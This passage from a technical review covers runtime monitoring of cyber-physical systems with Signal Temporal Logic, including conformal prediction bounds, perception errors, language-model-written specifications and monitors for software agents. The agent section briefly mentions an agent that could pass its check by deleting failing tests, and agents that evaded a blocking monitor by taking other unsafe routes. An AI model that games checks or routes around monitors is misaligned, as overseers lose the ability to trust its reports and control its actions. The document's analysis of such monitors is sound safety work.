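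A third run is less convincing. Yu and colleagues report a violation at minute 10 and state that an ordinary monitor would be undecided. But the heater can keep the room in range from any temperature between 20 and 25 °C, so if success is already impossible at minute 10, the temperature must be out of range. Either an ordinary monitor would also report the violation then, or the early report is a false alarm caused by an approximation in the computed sets.

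### Limits of the model

Exact feasible sets are hard to compute for nonlinear systems. A monitor misses violations that are already unavoidable if the computed set is too large, and reports violations that the system could still avoid if the set is too small. For safety-critical systems, Yu and colleagues recommend erring toward sets that are too small. Computing time grows only linearly with the formula's horizon, but it can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

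An incorrect model can also cause false alarms. If the monitor assumed that the car could return at no more than 0.2 metres per second, it would report a violation of F[0,3] φ at t = 3, when the car is 0.5 metres outside with two seconds left. This report would be wrong, because the car returns on time at t = 5.

The method cannot yet monitor formulas with one temporal operator inside another, such as F[0,6] G[0,3) φ or the recovery formula. Yu and colleagues leave these to future work.

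The early verdict also comes too late to prevent the violation, because by definition no input can still satisfy the formula. But it leaves time to limit the consequences. At t = 3, the car can still avoid going 1 metre over the line. In another example, the monitor reports after 9.5 minutes that a spacecraft will not reach its target area in time, so engineers can reschedule the rest of the mission.

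To prevent a violation, a controller has to use the feasible sets before it acts. At t = 2, it would allow only steering that keeps d at −0.4 or above at t = 3. An "undecided" verdict does not guarantee that the controller will avoid a violation, because it means only that suitable inputs exist, and the controller may not choose them.

### Learning from past prediction errors

Many systems with learned parts have no model accurate enough for this method. A program can instead learn from recorded runs to predict the signal, but then the monitor needs a bound on the prediction error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) apply it to STL in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. They want to judge the current run, because engineers may certify a system as 99% safe and then observe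 one of the unsafe 1% of runs.

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Train a predictor on some of the recorded runs.
2. Take K other runs, called calibration runs. For each, predict everything after a fixed time t from the samples up to t.
3. Compute each run's nonconformity score, which is the formula's robustness on the predicted run minus its robustness on the actual run. A positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic.
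4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted failure rate. Call this score C.
5. In a new run, predict the robustness at time t and subtract C. The result is a lower bound on the actual robustness.

With 2,000 calibration runs and a failure rate of 20%, the position is 2,001 × 0.8 = 1,600.8, so C is the 1,601st smallest score. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is no larger than C is therefore at least 1,601 / 2,001, or just over 80%. This guarantee holds for any predictor and any distribution, although a poor predictor makes C larger. Higher confidence requires more calibration runs, with a minimum of 99 for a 99% guarantee.

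Suppose a monitor must predict at t = 6 on the lane trace whether the car will satisfy G[0,3] φ, evaluated at t = 5. The predictor expects d to be 0.4 at t = 7 and 0.5 at t = 8, so the smallest of the four values from t = 5 to t = 8 is 0.3, measured at t = 5. If C is 0.25, the lower bound is 0.05, and the monitor gives an assurance that the formula will hold. But the car crosses the line at t = 7, and the actual robustness is −0.1. The run's score is 0.4, which exceeds C, so this is one of the runs for which the bound fails.

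A negative lower bound means only that the monitor can't give an assurance, so it does not predict a violation. Predicting a violation with the same confidence requires calibrating a bound for the negated formula.

Conformal prediction works for any formula with bounded intervals, including the recovery formula, but ordinary robustness is a poor quantity to predict for recovery. On the lane trace, R(6,2) has a robustness of only 0.1 at t = 2, so if C were 0.15, the monitor could give no assurance even if it predicted this recovery perfectly. The score can be the error in any measurable quantity, so the monitor can predict recovery time and durability instead.

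### Bounding the formula or the states

The procedure above, called the direct method, bounds the error in the formula's robustness but does not show which part of the formula is in doubt, or when. The indirect method bounds the errors in the predicted states, then computes the formula's robustness from the worst values within those bounds. In the lane example, suppose the predictions may be wrong by 0.5 metres at t = 7 and by 0.6 metres at t = 8. The lowest plausible d is then −0.1 at both samples, so the monitor gives no assurance and shows that both samples are in doubt.

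The bounds for all predicted steps must hold at the same time. Lindemann and colleagues ensured this by dividing the allowed failure rate among the steps. With five steps and a total of 20%, each bound may fail in only 4% of runs, so it is set at the 1,921st smallest of 2,000 errors instead of the 1,601st, which makes the method cautious. In an F-16 experiment in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023), bounds of this type contained 99.3% of the test runs, while the narrower bounds from a method that calibrated the steps together contained 95.3%.

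*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) divides the error at each step by the largest error the predictor made at that step on separate data. The largest of these ratios is the run's only score, so the failure rate doesn't have to be split and the 1,601st score is enough again. The paper applies this either to the predicted states or to the margins of the individual predicates.

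### When deployment differs from calibration

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, and the real system may behave differently. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume an upper limit ε on the distance between the two distributions of runs. One distance they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

If this distance is at most 0.05, an event with a probability of 85% in calibration has a probability of at least 80% in deployment. For an 80% guarantee, the monitor therefore uses the 85% position, 2,001 × 0.85, rounded up to 1,701. For other values of ε, the positions are:

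| Permitted shift ε | Position among 2,000 scores, for δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,601 |
| 0.05 | 1,701 |
| 0.10 | 1,801 |
| 0.15 | 1,901 |
| 0.19 | 1,981 |
| 0.20 or more | no finite bound |

Once the shift ε reaches the allowed failure probability δ, no amount of calibration data helps. If both are 0.2, for example, a fifth of the deployed runs could be of a kind that never occurs in calibration, with errors of any size. For the same reason, a 99% guarantee is possible only if the shift is below 0.01.

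### Experiments with aircraft, a robot arm and drones

For their F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues generated runs by adding random noise to the height at each instant of one simulated flight. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. The aircraft had to stay at least 60 feet up for 105 time steps, and the monitor predicted the last five. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.142, the bound was the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 scores.

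They repeated the test 50 times with 100 deployment runs each and plotted the coverage, the share of runs in which the robustness was at least the lower bound. The direct method reached the 80% target only with the correction for shift. The indirect methods reached it without the correction because they are more conservative. The noise at each instant was independent of earlier noise, so no predictor could have predicted it. The experiment therefore tests the statistical correction, but not whether a monitor can predict a dangerous manoeuvre.

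The robot arm, also simulated, had to pick up a box, show it to a human inspector and put it down elsewhere, moving slowly near the inspector. In deployment, the box's range of starting positions moved by 1 centimetre in each of two directions, so about one run in ten started outside the calibration range. The target was again 80%. For the direct method, ε was 0.051, which moved the bound from the 1,201st to the 1,278th of 1,500 scores. The indirect methods, which predicted 13 steps with ε = 0.076, all covered more than 80% of the runs. If they had divided the failure rate among the steps, they would have had no finite bound for any shift of 0.015 or more.

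Zhao and colleagues used only runs in which the arm put the box down near its target. The measured coverage therefore excludes runs with a failed grasp, which an operator would also want to be warned about.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the method to a simulated swarm of five drones. They trained the predictors at a reference speed of 6 and tested them at 5.9. The formula required the drones to avoid obstacles, reach a destination and stay in contact with an observer on the ground. With a target of 70%, they compared three neural networks as predictors (an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer). The times in the table come from a related test with the LSTM on the same swarm.

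| Method | Calibration time | Time to check a prediction | Coverage (LSTM, convolutional, transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 22.6 s | 0.05 s | 78%, 69%, 87% |
| indirect, from states | 0.09 s | 3.1 s | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| indirect, from predicates | 11.4 s | 0.09 s | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Each coverage figure comes from a single experiment with 100 test runs, so chance could explain the gap between 69% and the target. The transformer made the worst predictions but had the highest coverage with the direct method, because its large past errors led to a large C. High coverage alone therefore doesn't make a monitor useful. A monitor whose lower bound was always minus infinity would have 100% coverage but never give an assurance.

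### An average over runs

Lindemann and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds on average, not under each condition. Suppose the bound always holds on dry roads, which account for 90% of drives, and always fails on ice, which accounts for the other 10%. Overall coverage is 90%, which satisfies an 80% guarantee even though the monitor is useless on ice.

The guarantee limits wrong assurances to 20% of *all* runs, not 20% of the runs that receive an assurance. If the monitor gives an assurance in only 250 of 1,000 runs, the formula could fail in 200 of those 250 without contradicting the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues write that the formula holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the lower bound is positive, which is easy to misread as a guarantee about the assured runs alone.

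Coverage also depends on which runs are in the calibration set. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports an overall coverage of 93.4% for an F-16 monitored at t = 80 and plots how coverage varies between calibration sets. For an 80% target, the standard deviation of coverage between sets is about 4 percentage points with 100 calibration runs and just under 1 point with 2,000.

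The guarantee applies to one prediction at a fixed time. If a monitor makes ten predictions per run, each with a 20% failure rate, the failures could be spread so that every run contains one. To keep the failure rate for a whole run at 20%, one can allow each prediction a 2% failure rate or use the largest of the ten prediction errors as the run's score.

Zhao and colleagues partly account for differences between conditions by adding a second predictor, which estimates the likely size of the error from the observed samples. The bound widens with this estimate, so it could be wider on ice than on a dry road, but the guarantee would still hold only on average over both. If the monitor can detect before each prediction whether the road is icy, engineers can calibrate separately for ice and obtain a guarantee for icy drives as a group.

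### Choosing the size of the shift

A limit on the shift is difficult to justify without data from deployment. In the F-16 example, the small difference in noise adds up over 106 samples, and the total variation distance between whole runs is at least 0.46. A limit that large would leave no finite bound at δ = 0.2. The method still works because it needs only a limit on the shift in the scores, which Zhao and colleagues estimated from 1,000 runs of each distribution. This limit depends on the formula, the predictor and the time of prediction, so changing any of them requires a new estimate. An engineer who already had 1,000 runs from deployment could calibrate on them directly, without the correction.

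Zhao and colleagues reply that they estimated the shift only to validate the method. In practice, engineers can treat ε as a tuning parameter, as is common in robust control, where they design for a chosen amount of model error. This is a reasonable way to add a safety margin, but the 80% guarantee then holds only if the actual shift is no larger than the chosen ε.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use a small amount of deployment data instead of an assumed limit. They estimate how much more or less likely each type of run is in deployment than in calibration, and weight the calibration runs accordingly. Their program learns STL formulas from data and does not monitor a running system, but the same weighting could calibrate a monitor. The guarantee then depends on accurate weights, which are hard to estimate for types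 of runs that are rare in calibration.

### Acting on the warning

A statistical warning can come while the system can still prevent the violation, whereas a "violated" verdict from a feasible set comes only once prevention is impossible. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses such warnings. A safety override takes over when the lowest robustness within the prediction bounds is negative.

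But the override changes the distribution of runs. If the calibration runs had no override, the guarantee is about what would happen without one. It still applies up to the first warning in a run, because the override has not yet acted. After that, the system may enter situations that never occur in the calibration runs, and the guarantee doesn't cover later predictions.

The correction for shift partly solves this problem. If the override acts in at most 5% of runs, the rest are unchanged, so the total variation distance is at most 0.05. For δ = 0.2, the 1,701st score then gives a valid bound for the system with its override. However, the larger bound causes more warnings and therefore more overrides, so the 5% limit has to hold with the larger bound in use. If the override acts in 20% of runs or more, this argument gives no finite bound.

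Engineers can also keep the rule that triggers the override unchanged, record new runs with the override active and calibrate on those. The new bound is valid for the deployed system as long as they use it only to inform the operator. If it also triggered the override, the system's behaviour would change again and they would need new calibration runs.

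## Monitoring systems that learn and perceive

In a real car, d is an estimate, although every monitor so far has treated it as the car's exact position. A program finds the lane line in a camera image and computes the distance to it, and the result is sometimes wrong. Other requirements concern conditions that no simple sensor measures, such as whether a robot has put a block in the right box. The monitor then depends on a second program that turns images into predicates, and any mistake in that program affects the monitor's verdict.

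### A measurement error of 15 centimetres

Suppose each value in the lane trace may be wrong by up to 0.15 metres. Most samples are further than this from the line, so the error can't change whether the car was inside. The exceptions are t = 4 and t = 7. Both readings are −0.1, so the car may have been anywhere from 0.25 metres outside to 0.05 metres inside. This leaves four possibilities for the recovery formula at t = 2, with α = 6 and β = 3:

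| Car at t = 4 | Car at t = 7 | Recovery time | Durability | R(6,3)(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside | outside | 3 | 2 | false |
| inside | outside | 2 | 3 | true |
| outside | inside | 3 | at least 7 | true |
| inside | inside | 2 | at least 8 | true |

A monitor that treats the readings as exact reports the first row, even if sensor error caused the apparent violation at t = 7. It can just as easily make the opposite error. If the car was actually 0.1 metres outside at t = 7 but the sensor showed it 0.05 metres inside, the monitor would report a hold of at least seven seconds instead of two.

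At t = 2, the robustness of R(6,3) is only −0.1, so the verdict is unreliable. The robustness of the stabilization formula F[0,6] G[0,3) φ is 0.2, which is more than the possible error, so that verdict is reliable.

The margin can also be too conservative. R(6,2) has a robustness of only 0.1 at t = 2, but it is true in all four rows of the table. A monitor that runs the usual recursion with an interval of ±0.15 around each reading computes [−0.05, 0.25] and leaves the formula undecided. A complete monitor would give a verdict whenever the readings determine one. According to *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024), researchers have only recently begun to study complete monitors for STL.

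Whether the error is constant also matters. A badly mounted camera adds the same error to every reading, while image noise changes from one reading to the next. ISO 5725, a standard on measurement accuracy, treats these two kinds of error separately. If the whole error in the lane trace is a constant offset, the car was either outside at both t = 4 and t = 7 or inside at both, so only two of the four possibilities remain.

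The 2024 paper applies the same distinction to time stamps, whose delay can be constant or fluctuating. A constant delay does not change the measured recovery time, because the departure and the return are recorded equally late. A delay that fluctuates by half a second can change the measured recovery time by half a second, so a return exactly on the deadline can be recorded as a miss.

### Between the samples

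If the car had swerved out of its lane and back between t = 8 and t = 9, its second return would have been cut short, but the lane trace would look the same. Sampling can also miss brief returns. If the car had momentarily touched the lane between t = 2 and t = 3, that would count as the first return, and R would be false for any β longer than that touch.

The limits on sideways movement from the prediction example can rule out the swerve after t = 8 if they also apply between samples. The car is 0.2 metres inside the line at t = 8 and can move outwards at no more than 0.6 metres per second, so it needs at least a third of a second to reach the line. It can move back at no more than 0.4 metres per second, so it needs at least another second to reach its position at t = 9, 0.4 metres inside the line. Leaving the lane and returning would therefore take at least 1.3 seconds, but the samples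 are only one second apart, so the car cannot have left its lane between them.

Measurement error weakens this argument. If both readings could be 0.15 metres too high, the car may have been only 0.05 metres inside at t = 8 and 0.25 metres inside at t = 9. Moving to the boundary and back would then take about 0.7 seconds, which leaves time for a short departure between the readings.

General results on sampling are harder to apply to recovery. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) notes that robustness computed from samples only approximates the robustness of the continuous signal, and that the known bound on the difference holds only if the sampling is dense enough for the formula. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) shows how far samples preserve the truth of a formula, but its main results exclude formulas with one temporal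 operator inside another. The recovery and stabilization formulas both have this structure, so engineers have to argue from the dynamics of the particular system.

### When the system and its monitor make the same mistake

Suppose a camera mistakes a seam in the asphalt, 0.6 metres beyond the lane line, for the line itself. Every reading of d is then 0.6 metres too high. The lowest value in the lane trace becomes 0.1 instead of −0.5, so the monitor reports that the car was always in its lane, even though it crossed the line. If the controller steers by the same readings, it will not correct the departure either.

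Adding more formulas doesn't help, because they all use the same wrong values. Requiring a larger margin helps only against errors smaller than the margin, and recognition errors have no natural upper limit. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian reports an empty road, not a pedestrian a few centimetres out of position.

A monitor can detect some of these mistakes by comparing its estimate of d with one from a different source, such as satellite positioning and a map. If the two estimates differ by more than, say, 0.3 metres, the lane-keeping verdict is unreliable, although the comparison doesn't identify which estimate is wrong. The check misses errors when both sources are wrong in the same way, as can happen with two cameras in fog or two neural networks trained on the same images.

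### Estimating margins from images

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train neural networks to monitor past-time STL formulas from images alone. Operators may change the requirements after deployment, so one trained network should serve many formulas. The researchers compare two designs, each with seven predicates on quantities such as clearance and speed:

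- The rolling monitor estimates the current margin of each predicate from the last four images. It stores these estimates and evaluates the formula on them.
- The semantic-basis monitor estimates the results of temporal operators directly. For each predicate, it gives the robustness of "always" and "eventually" over five past windows, which reach 1 to 16 steps back. Taking minimums and maximums of these 70 numbers gives the robustness of any combination with "and" and "or".

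Both monitors subtract an allowance for error, calibrated by conformal prediction, and certify that a requirement is satisfied if the result is still positive. The reported bound should be correct with 90% probability at a randomly chosen time in a run.

The rolling monitor's allowance has to cover the worst error at any sample in the window, so it grows with the window's length. In a simulated crossing with a robot and three pedestrians, the allowance for one predicate rose from 0.21 for the shortest window to 2.25 for the longest. The semantic-basis monitor's allowance rose only from 0.33 to 0.56.

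The rolling monitor is more flexible than the semantic-basis monitor because it can evaluate any past-time formula with bounded windows over its predicates. For lane keeping, it can raise an alarm when the vehicle leaves the lane again too soon after returning, provided that the network also has a predicate for being outside the lane. That alarm needs one temporal operator inside another, so engineers would have to add it to the semantic-basis monitor before training.

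The researchers also tested both monitors on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They rendered 64 × 64 pixel overhead images from the recordings, so the test included real traffic but not real camera errors. The table shows results for "always" over the last four steps, with the semantic-basis monitor first in each pair. The researchers classify the predicates p_s, p_τ and p_h as safety-critical.

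| Predicate | True at | Certified as satisfied | Violations wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| front clearance | 100% of steps | 96.9% / 91.0% | – |
| p_s | 96% | 85.0% / 71.9% | 31.9% / 10.4% |
| p_τ | 62% | 32.6% / 16.3% | 7.4% / 1.4% |
| p_h | 40% | 21.2% / 14.1% | 2.0% / 0.3% |
| p_s, p_τ and p_h together | 34% | 2.6% / 0.2% | 0.2% / 0.0% |

Coverage stayed above the 90% target for every formula, but the coverage guarantee does not limit the share of violations that the monitor misses, which matters to an operator who needs warnings. In the row for p_s, the requirement failed at only 4% of steps, and the semantic-basis monitor wrongly certified almost a third of them. These errors amount to about 1.3% of all steps, well within the permitted 10%.

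A stricter calibration, which covers every instant of a run at once, produced no wrong certifications. But the semantic-basis monitor then certified p_s at only 52% of steps and never certified the three predicates together. Hoxha and colleagues also report zero false certifications for a lane-change rule with three clearances, but that rule was true at practically every step, so there were almost no steps where a false certification was possible.

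### Comparing images with reference images

Clearance has a unit and a true value, so researchers can measure a network's error. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to monitor concepts that are hard to express as measurable quantities, such as "the gripper is holding the object". A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. An engineer supplies reference images of the concept, and the predicate is true if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of any reference image.

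In one example, the references show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four images, the distance to the nearest reference is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance exceeds the threshold, so "always not grasped" is false with a robustness of about −0.02. Because this margin is in embedding distance rather than metres, it doesn't show how large a physical change or sensor error would reverse the verdict.

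Embedding Temporal Logic has the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", but without time intervals. It can specify that a robot must grasp an object and later release it, but it can't set a deadline α or a minimum hold time β.

Kapoor and colleagues score the predicates by precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true instances that the monitor detects. F1 combines the two into one number with a maximum of 1. F1 was 0.85 for detecting that a simulated car had reached a goal region, and the monitor judged the order of two goals correctly in every test run. On simulated robot-arm tasks, F1 was 0.96 for picking and placing, 0.90 for stacking and 0.59 for sorting blocks by colour. The average across these three tasks was 0.82, slightly above the 0.79 of the best competing method.

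On five recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset, the monitor reached an average F1 of 0.81 and found the right order of phases in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, reached 0.39 and found the right order in two. Current vision-language models are far more capable, so its results are weak evidence of how they would perform.

In a further test on DROID, the predicate for "released" had a recall of 1.0 but a precision of only 0.162, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The predicate agreed with the correct labels on only 16.3% of images, so it must have been true for almost all of them. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor correctly identified the order "hold, then release" in all 15 test episodes, but they had selected only episodes with a grasp followed by a release. A "released" predicate that was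 always true would have passed the same test as long as the monitor detected a grasp before the last image.

### What "satisfied" means for a learned predicate

If φ means "the car is in its lane" and a monitor with exact measurements reports that "always φ" is satisfied, then the car stayed in its lane. With a learned predicate, the same verdict means only that a network classified every image as "in the lane". The logic guarantees that the verdict follows from these classifications, but not that they are correct. Testing can show whether they match the car's real position, but only for conditions like those in the test. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes the general problem that language models have made predicates easy to evaluate but difficult to trust.

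How much a classification error matters also depends on the temporal operator. The simulated car's goal predicate missed 17% of the images in which the car was at its goal. "Eventually at the goal" can still be evaluated correctly, because one detection is enough. A three-second hold is much more sensitive to errors, because at the simulation's 20 images per second it needs 60 correct classifications in a row.

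A more permissive threshold reduces misses. Kapoor and colleagues can calibrate it so that the predicate detects every true instance in at least 90% of new runs. For the goal region, this raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Such a threshold is cautious for a formula like "never near the obstacle", where extra detections cause false alarms, but not for "always in the lane", where they hide departures.

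The recovery formula ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ contains φ both with and without a negation, so no single threshold errs on the safe side for the whole formula. The threshold can hide a departure if it is too generous or break up a real hold if it is too strict. It is safer to treat images close to the threshold as uncertain and report a verdict only if every way of classifying them gives the same result. The table of four possibilities for the lane trace uses this method.

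### Requirements written by a vision-language model

Learned components can also write the requirements. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that follows instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, reads the instruction and an image of the scene, then writes an STL formula using a fixed library of predicates, such as "grasped" and "placed". The formula contains constraints that apply throughout the task, such as avoiding obstacles, and a sequence of goals with time windows.

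STeP splits the formula into subtasks and attaches the lasting constraints to each, so that the robot does not drop a safety requirement when it moves on to the next goal. A controller then plans movements that increase the formula's robustness. A monitor checks the result and calls the language model again, which the researchers term a recall, in two cases:

- The robustness of a safety constraint falls below a threshold.
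- A goal's time window ends before the robot has reached the goal.

Each time the language model is called again, it receives the original formula, the previous plan and a log of recent images, robot states and robustness values. It can then change the plan while keeping the original requirement.

In the drawer experiment, the robot was instructed to close a drawer, but a ketchup bottle inside blocked it. The first attempt ran out of time and triggered a recall. In the log, the robustness of "closed" had stopped improving while the drawer was still open, which suggested an obstruction. With up to three recalls, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the log.

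If the log made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The version without the log also lacked the earlier images and robot states, so the experiment doesn't show that the robustness values, which Torshizi and colleagues emphasize, caused the improvement. Even with the log, nine of the 20 trials failed.

In a larger simulated test, STeP completed 80% of 49 combinations of tasks and constraints without a violation. SmolVLA, a learned policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions, completed 14%, and a version of STeP that used a cost function instead of STL completed 20%. Explicit requirements therefore helped a great deal in this test, but STeP read object positions directly from the simulator, so perception errors could not affect its controller or monitor.

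On the real arm, a perception module supplies these positions to both the controller and the monitor. If it estimates a cup's position as 5 centimetres to the left of the true one, the arm puts the cup down in the wrong place and the monitor reports the placement as correct. The language model can also write the wrong formula, which the monitor then checks as written.

The controller also has trouble with timing because it looks only 1.6 seconds ahead. A distant deadline has little effect on its movements until shortly before it expires. Torshizi and colleagues note that the robot can wait if it is early but can do little to catch up if it is late.

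### Software agents

Agents built on language models can also act without a body, for example by editing files, sending email or placing orders. Their traces consist mainly of discrete events, such as tool calls, so researchers mostly use logics for sequences of events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing the safety of such agents. Temporal logic was the formal basis of 13. STL appeared in only two, both about translating ordinary language into formulas. The survey defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a temporal-logic formula over that sequence.

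*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that records each tool call as an event with a name, arguments, a status and an output, and checks whether the calls follow rules about their order. For example, a program that detects moving objects in dashcam video must not use an estimate of the camera's motion until another program has validated it. The monitor can tie this rule to a particular estimate, so validating a different file does not satisfy it. It can also block a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step.

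On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. A language model that judged each whole run caught 48 violations with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec, which checks each action as the agent proposes it, caught 34 with 12 false alarms.

VIGIL's errors resemble those caused by sampling a signal or writing a formula badly. In one missed violation, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. The monitor recorded only the call to the script, not the actions inside it, just as sampling can miss a swerve between two samples. In one false alarm, a language model had translated a rule about bulk changes to a calendar without the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged a single change.

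VIGIL's policies can require a response, but they limit the wait by the number of events rather than by time. An agent that must correct an error within the next ten events could do nothing for an hour without exceeding the limit. Barke and Murali list real-time deadlines among the requirements they did not find in existing work on agents but consider a natural extension.

A recovery requirement with α and β needs a numeric signal that has a value even while the agent is idle. Suppose an agent maintains a website, and let e be the percentage of visitors' requests that fail, measured once per minute. With φ standing for e ≤ 1 and time in minutes, the requirement could be

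G ( e ≤ 20 ) ∧ G ( ¬φ → R(10,60)(φ) )

The site must never fail on more than 20% of requests. If the failure rate exceeds 1%, it must return to 1% or lower within ten minutes and stay there for an hour. The measurement should come from a source that the agent can't change. For example, an agent that must bring the number of failing tests back to zero could delete the tests.

### Which violations an agent can undo

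Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. A survey by Dantas and colleagues reports a study of agents that handle transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey cautions that this result comes from a single study.

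Barke and Murali distinguish violations by whether the agent can still recover. If it has relied on outdated information, skipped a confirmation or chosen an incompatible item, the monitor can block the next action, request the missing information or have the agent make a new plan. Once the agent has sent an email, submitted an order, disclosed private data or carried out a destructive operation, later steps can't simply repair the run, so Barke and Murali recommend stopping, restarting or handing the case to a person.

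Whether a violation is recoverable can depend on timing as well as the type of action. A shop may let a customer cancel an order within an hour, so a violation caused by placing the order is recoverable until then. A recovery requirement for such an order needs a time limit α shorter than the cancellation period.

A recovery requirement does not suit the disclosure of private data, even if a suitable signal seems to exist. Suppose a monitor counts the private files that are publicly accessible. An agent publishes one by mistake and removes it two minutes later. The count returns to zero and stays there, so R(10,60) is true, but someone may have copied the file before then. The specification should therefore require that the count never rise above zero, and the monitor has to check this before the agent publishes the file.

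## Requirements that the logic cannot state

The rule about private files is easy to state in STL because it limits one quantity at every instant. Other reasonable recovery requirements concern a total, an earlier value, a whole set of runs or the reason a car came back, and plain STL can state these only clumsily or not at all.

### Total time outside the lane

Suppose a car may spend at most five seconds outside its lane during a drive, however many departures it makes. The recovery formula judges each departure separately. Here is the lane trace next to a second drive:

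| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lane trace | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| second drive | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both drives contain two departures, and both satisfy G[0,7] ( ¬φ → R(6,2)(φ) ). But the first car is outside at four samples and the second at seven. The second drive even has the higher robustness for "always φ", at −0.4 compared with −0.5.

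Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator for such totals. The formula C[a,b]^τ ψ is true at t if ψ holds at τ or more of the samples from t + a to t + b. An upper limit on one condition becomes a lower limit on its opposite. The interval [0,12] contains thirteen samples, so "at most five outside" means "at least eight inside":

C[0,12]^8 φ

The lane trace has nine samples inside and satisfies this formula. The second drive has six and violates it.

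STL can express totals on sampled signals, although the paper states that it cannot. A formula can list every possible choice of eight samples and require the car to be inside at all eight samples of at least one choice. For thirteen samples, this gives 1,287 alternatives, and the number soon becomes unmanageable for longer recordings.

The robustness of C[a,b]^τ ψ is the τ-th largest robustness of ψ in the window. "Eventually" is the case τ = 1, and "always" is the case where τ equals the number of samples. The eighth largest value is 0.3 in the lane trace and −0.1 in the second drive. A 0.25-metre error could put the first car outside at t = 8, but it would still be inside at eight samples.

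One of the paper's examples comes from IEEE Standard 1547-2018, which covers generators connected to a power grid. In any minute, the voltage may exceed 1.3 times its nominal peak for at most 16 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for at most 3 milliseconds and 1.7 times for at most 1.6 milliseconds. It may never exceed twice the peak. Such limits jointly restrict how far a signal deviates and for how long, which the recovery formula does not do. However, it is easy to make small errors when translating them into a formula. With one sample every 0.1 milliseconds, the paper's formula requires at least 600,000 − 16 samples below 1.7 in the interval [0,600000]. That interval contains 600,001 samples, so the formula allows 17 samples above the limit instead of 16.

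### Monitoring a total

To find the τ-th largest value as the window moves, the monitor keeps two heaps, data structures that give quick access to their smallest or largest element. The first contains the τ largest values in the window, and the second contains the rest. Each new sample goes into one of the heaps, and the monitor moves values between them to keep exactly τ in the first. The robustness is the smallest value in the first heap. The work per sample grows only with the logarithm of the window length, but the monitor must store the whole window.

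As with the standard operators, the monitor can reach a verdict early. The second drive violates the limit at t = 8, with its sixth sample outside, and the lane trace satisfies it at t = 11, with its eighth sample inside.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 simulated minutes of a small power grid. The largest saving they report, 46% of simulation time, was for the plain limit of twice the peak, which needs no new operator. For the three cumulative limits, early stopping saved 33%, 31% and 1%. Monitoring all the limits together took about 2 seconds per run, compared with 54 seconds for a full simulation.

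The second test concerned an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. A patient's blood glucose should be above 180 mg/dL for less than 25% of the day (360 minutes). In one simulated day, it was too high for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. Only the total exceeded the limit, and the monitor reported the violation at 20:55, during the third episode. Stopping early saved 17.5% of simulation time on average, but the simulations were so fast that monitoring took longer than simulating. For the combined glucose limits, 92 seconds of monitoring saved about 1.5 seconds of simulation. On a real patient, the monitoring time would hardly matter, since a new reading arrives only every five minutes.

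### Returning to an earlier value

"After a disturbance, the signal returns to within 10% of its earlier level" is a natural requirement when the right level varies. An STL predicate applies to values at one instant, so it can't compare the signal now with the signal before the disturbance.

Signal first-order logic can, because its formulas contain variables for times and values. If the car leaves its lane at t, the requirement is

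∃c ∈ [0,10] : |d(t + c) − d(t − 1)| ≤ 0.1 · d(t − 1)

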